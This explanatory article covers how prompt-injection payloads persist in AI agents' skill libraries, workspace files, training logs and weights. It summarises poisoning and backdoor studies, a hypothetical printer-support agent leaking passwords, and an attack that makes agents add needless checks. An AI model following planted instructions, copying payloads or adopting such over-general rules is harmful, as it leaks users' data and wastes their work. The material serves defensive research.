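# Adversarial instructions that persist in agent skills, generated code and fine-tuned weights

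## How agents store what they learn, and what erasing their notes leaves behind

An AI agent is persistently compromised when an attacker's instruction outlives the session in which the agent read it. The instruction may survive in the agent's notes, where an operator can find and delete it. Many agents now also turn their past work into reusable procedures, program files and training data, and deleting the notes does not remove copies of the instruction from any of those.

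A language-model agent consists of a large language model, which produces text, and ordinary software that gives the model its input and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as opening a web page or running a command. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) uses the word "harness" for everything around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives in every session), the accumulated memory, the skill libraries and the control code. The model itself is made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which change only through training. An operator can read most of a harness in a text editor, but nobody can read the weights that way.

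The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so an attacker who can add text to the page can add instructions too. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that travel between assistants, says it happens because language-model applications cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content. The payload is the attacker's instruction, code or trained behaviour that causes the harm. An infection is the presence of a payload in any store that an agent later reads, runs or trains on.

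In a chatbot without memory, a payload disappears when the conversation ends. Most agents, however, have a text memory made up of notes, summaries and conversation records that they save and read back later. A payload that gets into this memory can affect the agent weeks later, during a task unrelated to the page it came from.

Some payloads also include an instruction to pass them on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier project, Morris II, with establishing that such self-replicating prompts can cascade through applications like a computer worm. Morris II spread through email assistants that index incoming mail and use it to draft replies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated assistants that had private memories and no direct connection to one another, but whose users exchanged reports and other documents. In the larger simulations, the attack still reached 60–80% of agents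 running GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hand-offs. The main experiments helped the attacker by using an outside server to put a clean copy of the payload into each new document. Without the server, the payload degraded at every hop because models paraphrase and drop parts of what they store.

### Skill libraries

A skill is a reusable procedure that an agent keeps for later tasks, as written instructions, executable code or both. The idea of a growing skill library goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent that learns to play the video game Minecraft without any change to its model's weights. GPT-4 writes a program for a task, the game runs it, and any errors go back to GPT-4 for another attempt. A second GPT-4 instance then judges from the agent's state whether the task succeeded. If it did, the system stores the program under a description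 of what it does. For each new task, the agent fetches the five programs whose descriptions fit best.

Two features of Voyager matter for cleanup. First, before storing a program, Voyager checks that it completes its task, so a program that also does something else could well pass. Second, other agents can use its library of stored programs. When Wang and colleagues gave the library to AutoGPT, AutoGPT completed 4 of 12 runs on new tasks in a fresh world, compared with none without it. A payload in such a library would presumably transfer just as easily.

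*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) stores rules instead of programs. Its agent keeps a pool of records of what it saw and did on each task. A model compares failed attempts with successful ones and maintains a separate list of general rules, which it can add, edit, or vote up and down. Every later task prompt contains the whole list and a few records of successes on similar tasks. The prompt for extracting rules includes an instruction not to mention the attempts, so that the rules apply generally. As a result, the rules don't point to the records behind them. Emptying the pool would remove the example records from future prompts but leave every rule in place.

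The list of lessons that *ExpeL* presents as an improvement on raw logs is, in security terms, a derived artifact, something the system produces from an earlier record and stores separately. To find derived artifacts, an operator needs their lineage, the record of which inputs went into each one. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows why lineage has to cover more than one step. Its web-browsing agent extracts routines from attempts that a model judges successful and replaces the specifics with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food becomes a search for any product. Later routines build on earlier ones. For example, a routine for finding a place by name became the opening steps of a routine for finding its zip code. If the first routine had carried a payload, the second could have inherited it even though it was learned from a clean task. Developers accept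 such complications because the method works. The agent completed 35.5% of tasks on the WebArena benchmark, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent.

Skills have since become a standard file format. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. At startup, the agent sees only each skill's name and description, and it opens the instructions when a task seems to need them. It can run a bundled script without reading the code, which saves space in the prompt. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit the rest.

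*EvoSkill* (2026) observed in March 2026 that people still wrote most skills by hand, but that is changing. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, creates skills when it solves hard problems and loads them automatically for similar tasks. Its documentation home page lists memory and skills as separate features (Nous Research, *Hermes Agent*). New skills need approval only if the user has switched on the approval step (Nous Research, *Skills System*).

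### Files and programs

Agents with access to a computer also write ordinary files, some of which are instructions to the agent itself. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a framework that unconditionally loads the files in the agent's workspace into the system prompt at the start of every session. The model then treats any directive in them as authoritative, so an attacker who persuades the agent to edit such a file can change the instructions it follows in later sessions.

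Other files are programs, which can run without the model acting on them. Once a scheduler or other software starts a script, the script runs with whatever permissions it has, and replacing the model would not change how it runs.

### Model weights

Learning through the harness is popular partly because retraining after every session is too expensive, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode general ability, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* notes. Some deployed systems still update their weights, using many users' interactions at once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor does this for its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the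 weights, and runs evaluations to check for regressions before release. A new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can go live every five hours. If an operator discovers a bad log a day late, four new checkpoints may already have gone live, though one log among billions of tokens may well leave no usable trace.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MetaClaw*, combine both kinds of learning in a single agent. They describe the agent as a pair $(\theta, S)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the skill library. When enough failed tasks have accumulated, a model called the evolver reads the records and writes new skills:

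$$S_{g+1} = S_g \cup \mathcal{E}(S_g, D_g)$$

Here $g$ is the library's version number, $D_g$ is the set of failure records collected under version $g$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evolver. The union $\cup$ adds the new skills to the old ones, and the rule has no term for removing a skill, so the library only grows. Skills can also be used in tasks other than the ones they came from. In the MetaClaw set-up that *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested, keyword matching picks one category of task-specific skills for each request, and if no keyword matches, the agent gets the first category in the library.

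The weights change more slowly, over days or longer. MetaClaw trains while the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting, and it adjusts a small add-on to the model called a LoRA adapter. It discards the failure records that produced new skills, because their scores predate those skills, and trains on later records. This is a rule about data quality, and Xia and colleagues do not present it as a security measure. An infected skill would be in the prompt while the agent generated the later records, so it could still affect the weights after the original record was discarded.

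*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model with written rules in its prompt, then tested it without them. Training alone had barely improved the airline fee and price calculations that the rules covered, because the model still needed the written rules for those facts. The experiment involved no attacker, but it is a reason not to assume that everything in a training log ends up in the model.

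### The stores compared

In the table, the source record is the log of the task during which the payload arrived. The dataset has its own row because it can contain a payload before any training happens.

| Store | What writes to it | What reads or runs it | Form a payload takes there | What deleting the source record removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | The agent, during or after a task | The model, when the harness adds notes to its prompt | A sentence in a note, summary or log | The payload, unless another note repeats it |
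| Skill library | A model that distils experience records; people who install skills | The model reads the instructions; the computer runs any script | A step in a procedure, or lines of code | Nothing, unless the system tracks lineage and deletes along it |
| Files and programs | The agent, through its file and command tools | The harness at session start; schedulers and other software | A directive in a configuration file, or code | Nothing |
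| Training dataset | Software that exports logs | The next fine-tuning run | An example of the harmful behaviour, possibly with a reward attached | Nothing, if the dataset holds its own copy |
| Model weights | A fine-tuning run | The computer, each time the model produces text | A changed tendency, with no text to search for | Nothing |

### A support agent and its poisoned web page

A hypothetical company sells office printers and uses an agent for customer support. When a customer reports an error code, the agent searches the web and opens a page of repair advice. On the page, an attacker has planted an instruction to send the printer's diagnostic file, which contains network passwords, to an outside address as part of the repair. The agent sends the file. Because the rest of the advice is sound, the printer works again, and the agent logs the task as a success.

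That night an evolver reads the log and writes a skill for this error code, with the upload as one of its steps. On Tuesday the agent writes a script that collects diagnostic files from customers' printers and uploads them. It sets the script to run nightly. On Wednesday the week's successful logs go into the dataset for Friday's fine-tuning run. (MetaClaw would send a given record either to the evolver or to training, but this agent has a cruder design and uses the same log for both.) On Thursday an operator notices the strange address and erases the agent's text memory, including Monday's log.

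The skill, the script, the exported log and the web page all remain. The script uploads files again on Thursday night. When the next customer has the same error code, the agent uses the skill, which causes another upload. The agent then logs the task, putting the payload back into the text memory that the operator had just emptied. If nobody stops Friday's run, the weights may also come to contain the payload.

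Some of these copies could be harmless, since an evolver may drop the upload step as irrelevant and the model may learn nothing from a single log. But Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillJack* that most attacks working through derived skills still worked after the source records were gone, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw in *EVOMAL* that coding agents copied planted skills into new ones that outlasted the originals. The erasure has also made the operator's job harder, because Monday's log was the best evidence of where the skill and the script came from.

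### What cleanup is supposed to achieve

"Removing the infection" can refer to three different goals, and an operator can reach one of them without the others.

Deleting the source means getting rid of the record through which the payload entered. The operator did this on Thursday, and the uploads continued.

Stopping the behaviour means preventing the harm, whatever is still in storage. The printer company could block outgoing traffic to the attacker's address, so both the skill and the script would fail at the upload step. *Share-Borne AI Virus* concedes that strict limits on outbound connections would disable the server-assisted attack in its main experiments, leaving only the weaker version that assistants reproduce from memory. Such controls are also fast, which matters a lot while passwords are leaking. But the payload remains, and it works again as soon as someone relaxes the block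 or moves the agent's skill library to a machine without one.

To stop the behaviour from returning, the operator needs a purge, which removes the payload and everything derived from it. The printer company has to remove the skill and any later skills built on it, the script and its scheduler entry, the exported log, and, after Friday, the new checkpoint. It also has to keep the agent away from the web page, or the agent will pick up the payload again as it did on Monday. Without lineage, the operator has to search for these items, and the weights can't be searched for the payload.

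A purge is also harder to confirm than a block. The infected skill does nothing until a customer reports a particular error code, so an agent that behaves well on a dozen other tasks may still be infected. Weights can similarly contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a model has learned and that appears only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Deleting the skill that leaks the passwords also deletes the agent's instructions for fixing the printer.

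## How a poisoned experience becomes a stored skill

An agent that learns from its own work turns a poisoned log into a skill by the same steps it uses for any other log. Ying and colleagues divide those steps into loading, transforming, storing and routing. The system loads an experience record, which may come from the agent's own logs, a shared pool or a downloaded dataset. A language model, the extractor, transforms the record into a skill with a name, a description and a body of instructions or code. The system stores the skill in a separate library. When a new task arrives, a router picks the skills that seem relevant and gives them to the agent. The attacker needs only to get a record into the pool, and cannot edit the library, change the extractor or control what the router picks.

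An extractor is supposed to keep what will be useful next time and drop the rest. In the printer example, the upload happened during a successful task, so it looks like part of the method, while the web page that contained the upload instruction looks irrelevant. Someone who reviews the skill later sees a support routine with an upload step, which many legitimate routines also have, but not the page the step came from.

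Compression can also destroy a payload, for instance if the extractor keeps "upload the file" but loses the address.

### Detection before and after extraction

For SkillJack, published by Tencent in August 2026, Ying and colleagues wrote 150 logs in the format of AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications that includes music and payment services. In 65 logs, the agent took a harmful action that had an ordinary-sounding purpose. In 20 of these it sent out private data, in 15 it gained extra access, in 15 it moved money, and in 15 it leaked data only when a particular error occurred. In one, the user asks for a backup of a music library and the agent sends the whole library to an outside address. Another 65 logs described the same kinds of action in openly malicious language, and the last 20 contained no harmful actions.

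SkillX and Anything2Skill processed the same files. SkillX distils logs into many small skills, while Anything2Skill compiles mixed records into structured skills and can read a log as either a document or a conversation. A language model then classified each log and each resulting skill as malicious or not.

| System | Disguised logs that yielded a skill | Judge flagged, raw logs | Judge flagged, derived skills |
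|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | Essentially all | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, document mode | 27 of 65 | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, conversation mode | 7 of 65 | 100% | 28.6% |

A simpler detector, which searched for suspicious text patterns, also did worse after extraction. On SkillX its rate fell from 44.6% to 11.0%.

The drop from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates the loss, because the first figure is a share of logs and the second is a share of skills. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 disguised logs, about four per log, and some of those skills are harmless on their own. The music log, for example, yielded a harmless skill that retrieves every song in the library and a harmful one that emails song details to a backup. If each log's harmful action ended up in one skill out of four, even a perfect judge would flag only about 25% of the skills. Anything2Skill's document mode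 allows a fairer comparison because it made 30 skills from 27 logs. There, the share the judge flagged fell from 100% to 44.4%. In another part of the study, the judge flagged only 26.7% of the same 30 skills, so its verdicts seem somewhat inconsistent.

Splitting the attack across skills also makes it harder to detect, because a reviewer who looks at one skill at a time may never see the step that collects the data together with the step that sends it.

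Labels also account for some of the loss. The judge flagged 36.7% of 30 SkillX skills when Ying and colleagues showed it only the code, but 10.0% when they included the name and documentation. The extractor writes those labels, so the attacker gets a harmless-looking description without editing the library.

The disguise also mattered. Anything2Skill's document mode made no skills from the 65 openly malicious logs, and the judge flagged 27.0% of the skills that SkillX made from them. Conversation mode rejected most of the disguised logs for a different reason, because it learns only from the user's turns and the harmful actions in these logs were in the assistant's turns. This restriction blocked much of the attack, but it would not help against a payload in the user's turns.

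### How often the router picks an infected skill

A stored skill has no effect until the router picks it. Ying and colleagues gave SkillX's router 32 tasks that resembled the attacks and 15 clean ones. In 18 of the attack tasks (56.2%) and 3 of the clean tasks (20.0%), the router picked a skill that counted as triggering. Rates on the attack tasks ranged from 28.6% for payments to 75.0% for gaining extra access. With Anything2Skill's document-mode skills, 58 of 65 attack tasks (89.2%) counted as triggering, and a malicious skill was also retrieved for 19 of 20 clean tasks.

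These rates come from very unusual libraries. In SkillX, 305 of the 356 skills available to the router came from poisoned logs, as did all 30 skills in the Anything2Skill library. A router would have far more harmless options in a library with five infected skills among hundreds of good ones.

No agent carried out an attack in these experiments, either. A task counted as triggered if the chosen skill satisfied a proxy that combined the pattern detector with the language-model judge. Taken literally, this definition excludes any skill that both detectors missed, so the 56.2% does not measure how often an undetected skill would cause harm. The proxy also can't determine whether the attacker's address survived compression. A skill that emails songs to "backup" leaks data if it still contains the address, but may be useless to the attacker otherwise.

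One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, did the extraction, the routing and the judging. It may tend to classify as benign the same kind of wording it produces when writing a skill. Ying and colleagues call their rates routing-level and acknowledge that they have not repeated the work with other models. Their closest test of execution was a check of the code that the agent wrote for four poisoned tasks and two clean ones. The code contained a dangerous call in three of the poisoned tasks and neither of the clean ones, but nobody ran it against a live service. Their small defence trials relied on rule-based checks and have similar limits.

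### The deletion test

Ying and colleagues tested whether infected skills still trigger attacks after their source logs are deleted, running the same 25 attack tasks under three conditions. The attack triggered in 17 tasks (68%) when the poisoned log was placed directly in the agent's context, and in 10 (40%) when the router chose from the derived skills instead. When they deleted the source logs and ran the skill condition again, it triggered in 8 (32%). The reported persistence rate of 80% is 8 divided by 10.

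The deletion left the skills alone, so all ten triggers should have remained. Ying and colleagues do not explain the drop to eight, but chance is the most likely cause. Each run includes at least two calls to a language model, one to choose a skill and one to judge it, and either call can return a different answer to the same input. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that in their own experiments on poisoned answer keys, fixing the random seed that selects the data does not make the model's outputs repeatable. If two tasks stopped triggering and no others started, an exact test for paired results gives p = 0.5, which is no evidence of a real change. The totals also don't show whether the eight tasks were among the original ten.

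The agent may also have still had access to the source logs during the first skill run, and they may have contributed to a trigger or two. The experiment's description makes this less likely, because the router selects from the skill library in both runs. Repeating the run without deleting anything would help test this. If the count still changed by a couple of tasks, the deletion probably had no effect.

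The 80% is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten initial triggers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Deleting the logs is still worthwhile because, when the agent read the logs directly, they triggered more tasks than the skills did.

### Poisoning with successful logs

SkillJack does not work on every pipeline. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it nine times on each of two other systems that turn experience into skills, Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. The full target behaviour reached a stored skill in three attempts on Trace2Skill and none on AutoSkill. The paper also tested another attack, PoisonedEvolution, which never succeeded in these trials. Of the 36 attempts in total, the systems rejected 24 and kept only part of the behaviour in nine.

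Their own attack uses logs that contain nothing false or malicious. The attacker selects up to 15 logs of tasks that the agent solved, each showing the same behaviour in a setting where it was correct. The attacker can't change the logs or the verification results, but can attach notes that credit the behaviour with the success. Because the logs cover different kinds of task, the extractor tends to store the behaviour as a general rule and omit the conditions that made it correct.

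One skill came from logs of data-processing tasks in which the output table needed new row numbers. It included an instruction to renumber rows after filtering, grouping or selecting data. On a later problem, the answer had to keep the original row numbers. The agent renumbered them and failed, although it had solved the same problem without the skill.

Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the poisoned skill turns a correct answer into a wrong one and the failure shows the target behaviour:

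$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i(1-K_i)B_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the agent solved test item $i$ before the attack, $K_i$ is 1 if it still solves the item afterwards, and $B_i$ is 1 if the target behaviour is visible in the result. All three are otherwise 0. The definition excludes items that the agent would have got wrong anyway. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 logs, the rates were:

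| Test | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| HANS: whether one sentence follows from another | 73.68% | 71.05% |
| PAWS: whether two sentences mean the same | 17.86% | 95.71% |
| DS1000: data-processing code | 30.56% | 36.64% |

The 95.71% in the abstract is the highest of the six rates. With GPT-5.5 in place of DeepSeek, the rates ranged from 17.24% to 52.30%. The 95.71% also doesn't quite fit the formula. The reported accuracies imply 210 test items, of which the agent solved 165 before the attack. No whole number out of 165 gives 95.71%, but 201 out of 210 does. The effect is very large either way, since accuracy on that test fell from 78.57% to 3.81%. But the test sets favour the attack, because Zhang and colleagues left out categories unrelated to the target behaviour, and the planted shortcut leads to the wrong answer on every HANS item. Accuracy on an everyday mix of work would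 presumably fall much less.

On some tests, the attacks depended heavily on the attached notes. With AutoSkill on HANS, removing the note that describes what would have happened without the behaviour cut the success rate from 73.68% to 1.03%. On DS1000, however, removing all the notes barely changed accuracy. A system that ignores contributors' notes and learns only from the logs could therefore block some of these attacks, but not all.

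SkillPoison makes cleanup harder in a way SkillJack does not. Its harm is usually a wrong answer rather than a theft, so it may look like an ordinary mistake. Even a perfect record of which logs produced the bad skill would only lead an operator to 15 correct logs. The operator would have no reason to delete any one of them, and has to recognise that the skill is too general.

### Warnings that become general rules

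*OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning; Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker with only an ordinary user's access can cause an agent to produce overgeneral rules. The attacker submits cases that each contain a task, a solution, and a warning that doing the task differently leads to some disaster. The agent reflects on the cases and writes the harmful rule itself.

The design calls for a method $m$ that is right for the attacker's unusual case but rarely right elsewhere:

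$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}[S(t,m)] < \epsilon$$

$D$ is the ordinary range of tasks, $S(t,m)$ is 1 if the method solves task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. In one example, the agent read about trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard and concluded that it must check the weather before making any travel booking. It then checked the forecast before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. One extra check is minor, but unnecessary calls on every task add up.

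With GPT-4o, the agent applied the planted rule on 59.14% of maths tasks, 52.00% of medical questions and 71.93% of tool-use tasks. Most of this effect depends on the warnings, as the maths rate was 14.57% when the cases contained only a task and a solution. The published examples also depart from the design. In one medical case, the "solution" names the wrong disease and the warning names the right one, so the case isn't locally correct. OEP is therefore better evidence that frightening examples lead to overgeneral rules than that correct examples do.

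Wang and colleagues also compared agents that summarise the cases into a rule with agents that see the raw cases. Summarising raised the attack's success rate from 47.14% to 59.14% in maths and from 34.29% to 52.00% in medicine. In SkillJack, the result was the opposite, and raw logs triggered more tasks than the skills derived from them. The difference may be due to the payload, since SkillJack depends on a specific action that a summary can omit, while OEP depends on an overly broad rule that the agent forms by summarising.

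The attack also worked on a skill module that Wang and colleagues built for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When the agent ran on GPT-5.4, its maths accuracy fell from 98.86% to 28.57%. On tool tasks its accuracy barely changed, but the average number of steps rose from 1.31 to 3.08. The rule persisted through ordinary use, and in the tool-use test the attack still succeeded about 72% of the time after 50 harmless queries.

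An auditing model that screened inputs and memories kept the success rates of four other attacks below 15% on maths tasks, but OEP still succeeded 40.29% of the time. A debate between several agents before anything entered memory lowered OEP's rate to 28.86%. The attack was weak when the attacker's cases made up only a small share of the batch that the agent reflected on, as is more likely for an agent with many users. In the SkillPoison experiments, an adapted version of OEP reached at most 20.52%, though the adaptation may have weakened it.

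### Poisoned answer keys

The attacker in Koh and colleagues' study supplies practice tasks with wrong reference answers but never touches the agent's logs. The target is SkillOpt, a system that improves a single written skill while the model's weights stay fixed. At each step, SkillOpt runs a batch of tasks and compares the results with the reference answers. A model called the Analyst studies the failures and proposes edits to the skill. SkillOpt merges and ranks the edits, applies the top few, up to a set limit, and keeps the new version only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation questions.

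Koh and colleagues put a marker in some of the practice questions and replaced their correct answers with a fixed phrase. An agent that answers these questions correctly then appears to fail, and the Analyst looks for a rule that would have produced the phrase. The resulting rule is a plain-text backdoor triggered by the marker.

On SearchQA, a set of short-answer questions, the attack poisoned 30% of 400 training questions. In all three runs, the finished skill produced the phrase on all 200 new questions with the marker and on none of 200 without it. In the one run with an unpoisoned counterpart, the infected skill answered 169 of 200 clean questions correctly and the clean skill answered 171, so an operator who checked only ordinary accuracy would have little reason to suspect an attack.

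On SpreadsheetBench, where the payload was an extra edit to a workbook, the same attack failed in all three runs. The Analyst received the marker, the phrase and the target cell in every relevant batch, but its instructions were to write general rules and avoid hardcoded values, so it left out the exact details. When Koh and colleagues changed the instructions to keep recurring details, the exact rule appeared among the proposed edits, but the ranking step cut it in two of three runs. In the third it survived, and the finished skill produced the planted edit in 32 of 40 marked workbooks. These obstacles are side effects of how SkillOpt writes skills, not deliberate security controls. They suggest that an extractor that favours general advice will often lose a payload that depends on an exact address or cell. SkillPoison and OEP don't have that weakness, because their payloads are general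 advice.

The validation step gave little protection on SearchQA because SkillOpt accepts or rejects all of a version's edits together. On a 40-question validation set, the backdoor rule alone left the average score unchanged at 0.1700. When it was combined with an unrelated edit that improved the answers, it passed every time, with a score of 0.3775 compared with 0.3725 for the good edit alone. Testing each edit separately would show that the backdoor rule doesn't improve the score, but many harmless edits don't either.

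The amount of poison did not reliably predict the outcome. In single runs, 5 poisoned examples out of 50 were enough, while 20 out of 200 were not. The finished rules also differed in which markers triggered them. One skill responded to two variants of the marker that were absent from the poisoned examples on all 400 questions, 200 for each variant, while another responded on one of 400. A test that uses only the attacker's original marker could therefore miss other markers that trigger the backdoor.

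Some early spreadsheet results were false positives, because the agent had opened experiment files that contained the target phrase. The apparent activations disappeared when Koh and colleagues ran the agent in an isolated workspace. All the results come from one optimiser and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

In two of the three SearchQA runs, the rule ended up in a section of the skill that the Analyst may not edit during ordinary steps, so further learning was unlikely to remove it soon. Koh and colleagues tested deleting the rule by hand in one run. The phrase had appeared on all 200 marked questions and appeared on none after the deletion, while accuracy on clean questions stayed at 174 of 200. They knew which lines to delete because they had planted the rule themselves.

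## How infected skills are copied after the original is deleted

Koh and colleagues removed their backdoor by deleting one rule from one skill. Such a deletion is enough only while the payload is in one place. Coding agents often use an existing program as a template for a new one, and if the existing program contains a payload, the new one may too. The copy is stored in the library under a new name as the agent's own work, so deleting the original doesn't remove it.

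Wu and colleagues at Queen's University call this self-poisoning. In August 2026 they published EvoMal, an attack designed to cause it, and tested whether an infection can survive when only copies remain.

### Running a skill and imitating it

An operator can stop a planted skill from running its payload by deleting the skill or blocking its name. But an agent can also read the skill's source code as an example while writing a new skill. If the agent copies the payload along with the useful code, the payload will run whenever the new skill does, and blocking the old name won't stop it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a blocklist of every planted name caught none of the 275 copies that the agents wrote.

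In these experiments, the agent could only imitate retrieved skills, because the harness pasted them into the prompt as text and gave the agent no command for calling them.

The planted skills were working helpers for software engineering. Each also contained what Wu and colleagues call a banner, a block of code that looked like routine infrastructure and led to the payload. The payload collected fake passwords and keys in a sandbox and sent them out. Agents that imitated a helper often reproduced its banner too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the banner about as often when it led to a harmless payload. Without the banner, it still copied the payload on 11.1% of tasks, so ordinary imitation is enough to cause some spread.

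Agents copied more when the planted skill suited the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied on 36% of tasks with the weakest matches and 71% of tasks with much closer matches. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) similarly reports that models that look up example code before writing their own were more likely to write vulnerable code when the example was closer to the request. That link may come partly from the attack itself, which planted vulnerable examples that matched the requests.

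### How often agents copied the payload

Wu and colleagues planted 8 malicious skills in a library of 232 harmless ones. They took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. They kept the 153 that mention software-engineering tools and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each. The retriever picked five skills for each task, as in Voyager.

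The self-poisoning rate is the share of tasks on which the agent writes and stores a new skill carrying the planted pattern. Wu and colleagues measured it for six models:

| Model | Self-poisoning rate | Control rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 13.7% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 0.7% |
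| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 2.0% |

These rates correspond to between 31 and 64 new infected skills per model, from eight originals.

For a copy to appear, the retriever has to pick a planted skill and the model has to imitate it. The retriever works from the task and the skill descriptions, so its picks were the same for every model. At least one planted skill was among the five for 120 of the 153 tasks, or 78.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the pattern on 64 of those 120, or 53.3%:

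$$\frac{120}{153}\times\frac{64}{120}=\frac{64}{153}\approx 41.8\%$$

The copies worked, too. On 62 tasks, the payload in DeepSeek's new skill ran and contacted a stand-in for the attacker's server.

The design raises these rates in two ways. The agent had to write a skill for every task, whereas many agents write one only occasionally. The 153 tasks were also the ones most likely to suit the planted helpers. On all 500 tasks, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%.

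DeepSeek's rate rose less than proportionally with the number of planted skills, from 19.6% with one to 41.8% with eight and 43.1% with sixteen. By these figures, an operator who found seven of the eight originals could still face nearly half the original rate.

### What the control counts

To find out how much the banner and payload add, Wu and colleagues ran the same tasks with both removed from the planted skills. The control rates appear to show how often the agent copied from the harmless helpers, because Wu and colleagues give the same figures for DeepSeek and Devstral elsewhere as rates of benign copying. They can't be infection rates, because the control skills contained nothing harmful to copy. The paper's stated test for an infected skill looks for parts of the banner, which the control skills lack, so the control runs must use a different test.

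The distinction matters most in a second experiment, in which the attacker rewrote the names and descriptions of the planted skills to suit a particular family of tasks. One family had only 15 tasks, all about fixtures in pytest, a Python testing tool. DeepSeek's self-poisoning rate there was 66.7% (10 tasks), and its control rate was 60.0% (9 tasks). The agent borrowed from the planted skills about as often with the banner as without it, presumably because they suited the work, but what it borrowed was harmful only in the attack runs. The similar rates therefore don't mean that most of DeepSeek's skills were infected without any attack, or that the attack did almost nothing.

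Subtracting the control rate therefore gives an estimate of how much the banner and payload increase copying. An operator needs the full rate to estimate how many infected skills to look for.

Qwen3 had the highest rate in this experiment, 86.7% on the same pytest tasks. That is 13 of 15 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96%. Across all 85 tasks in the three families, the six models' rates ranged from 35.3% to 63.5%. Wu and colleagues compare these with the untargeted attack's rates on all 153 tasks and attribute the increase to the better match. Some of the increase may instead come from the choice of tasks, since agents may copy more on these 85 regardless of the descriptions.

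### Withdrawing the planted skills

To test persistence, Wu and colleagues first had the agent work through all 153 tasks with the planted skills available. They then deleted all eight planted skills, discarded a random half of the others, and replaced everything they had removed with skills the agent had just written. The agent went through the same tasks five more times, and half the library changed after each round.

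Qwen3's self-poisoning rate rose from about 35% to 68% in the run where the planted skills were deleted. In a parallel run that kept them in the library throughout, the rate reached 66.7%, a difference of two tasks, so deleting them had no visible effect.

Two other models also stayed infected. Gemma's rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's ended 8% below where it started. GPT-OSS's rate fell slowly, to half its starting value by the fifth round. The rates for MiniMax and DeepSeek collapsed as soon as the planted skills were gone, and finished at 3% and 2% of their starting values.

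DeepSeek had copied more than any other model in the single-round test. But after the original skill was withdrawn, the retriever never picked one of DeepSeek's infected skills in 765 task attempts (153 tasks in each of five rounds). It never picked one of MiniMax's either. For each of the other four models, it picked infected copies between 287 and 741 times. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of skill each model writes. Qwen3 and Gemma wrote general helpers that fitted many later tasks, while DeepSeek's skills were specific to the task at hand.

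The copies could still spread. When the retriever picked one, the four models imitated it at least as often as they had imitated the planted originals. Qwen3 imitated copies 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the originals.

DeepSeek's collapse seems to depend more on the library than on the model. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where the payload travelled in shared documents, the attacker's goal reached an average of 98% of assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

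### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will continue by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) explain in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that estimates usually combine the chance of infection per contact, the rate of contacts and how long a person stays contagious. An outbreak should grow if the number is above one and end if it is below one.

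Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to a skill library. Suppose the retriever picks an infected skill for $q$ tasks in a round, and the agent copies the payload on a share $c$ of those tasks. The agent then writes $cq$ new infected skills. If a share $\phi$ of new skills survives into the next round's library, the reproduction number is

$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi$$

This treats the infection as a Galton–Watson process, a model that mathematicians first developed to study how family names die out. Each infected skill produces a random number of copies with average $\rho$, independently of the others. Starting from $Z_0$ infected skills, the expected number after $t$ rounds is

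$$\mathbb{E}[Z_t]=Z_0\,\rho^t$$

Two invented cases show why the threshold is a reproduction number of one. In the first library, the retriever picks each infected skill for four tasks per round ($q=4$), the agent copies its instructions half the time ($c=0.5$), and three quarters of new skills survive ($\phi=0.75$). The reproduction number is 1.5, so eight infected skills become 12 after one round, 18 after two, and about 61 after five.

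The agent in the second library copies more readily ($c=0.8$), but the retriever picks each infected skill for only one task per round ($q=1$). With the same survival, the reproduction number is 0.6, so the infection tends to die out despite the more frequent copying. Eight infected skills become an average of 4.8 after one round, 2.9 after two and about 0.6 after five. The chance that any are left after ten rounds is at most 5%.

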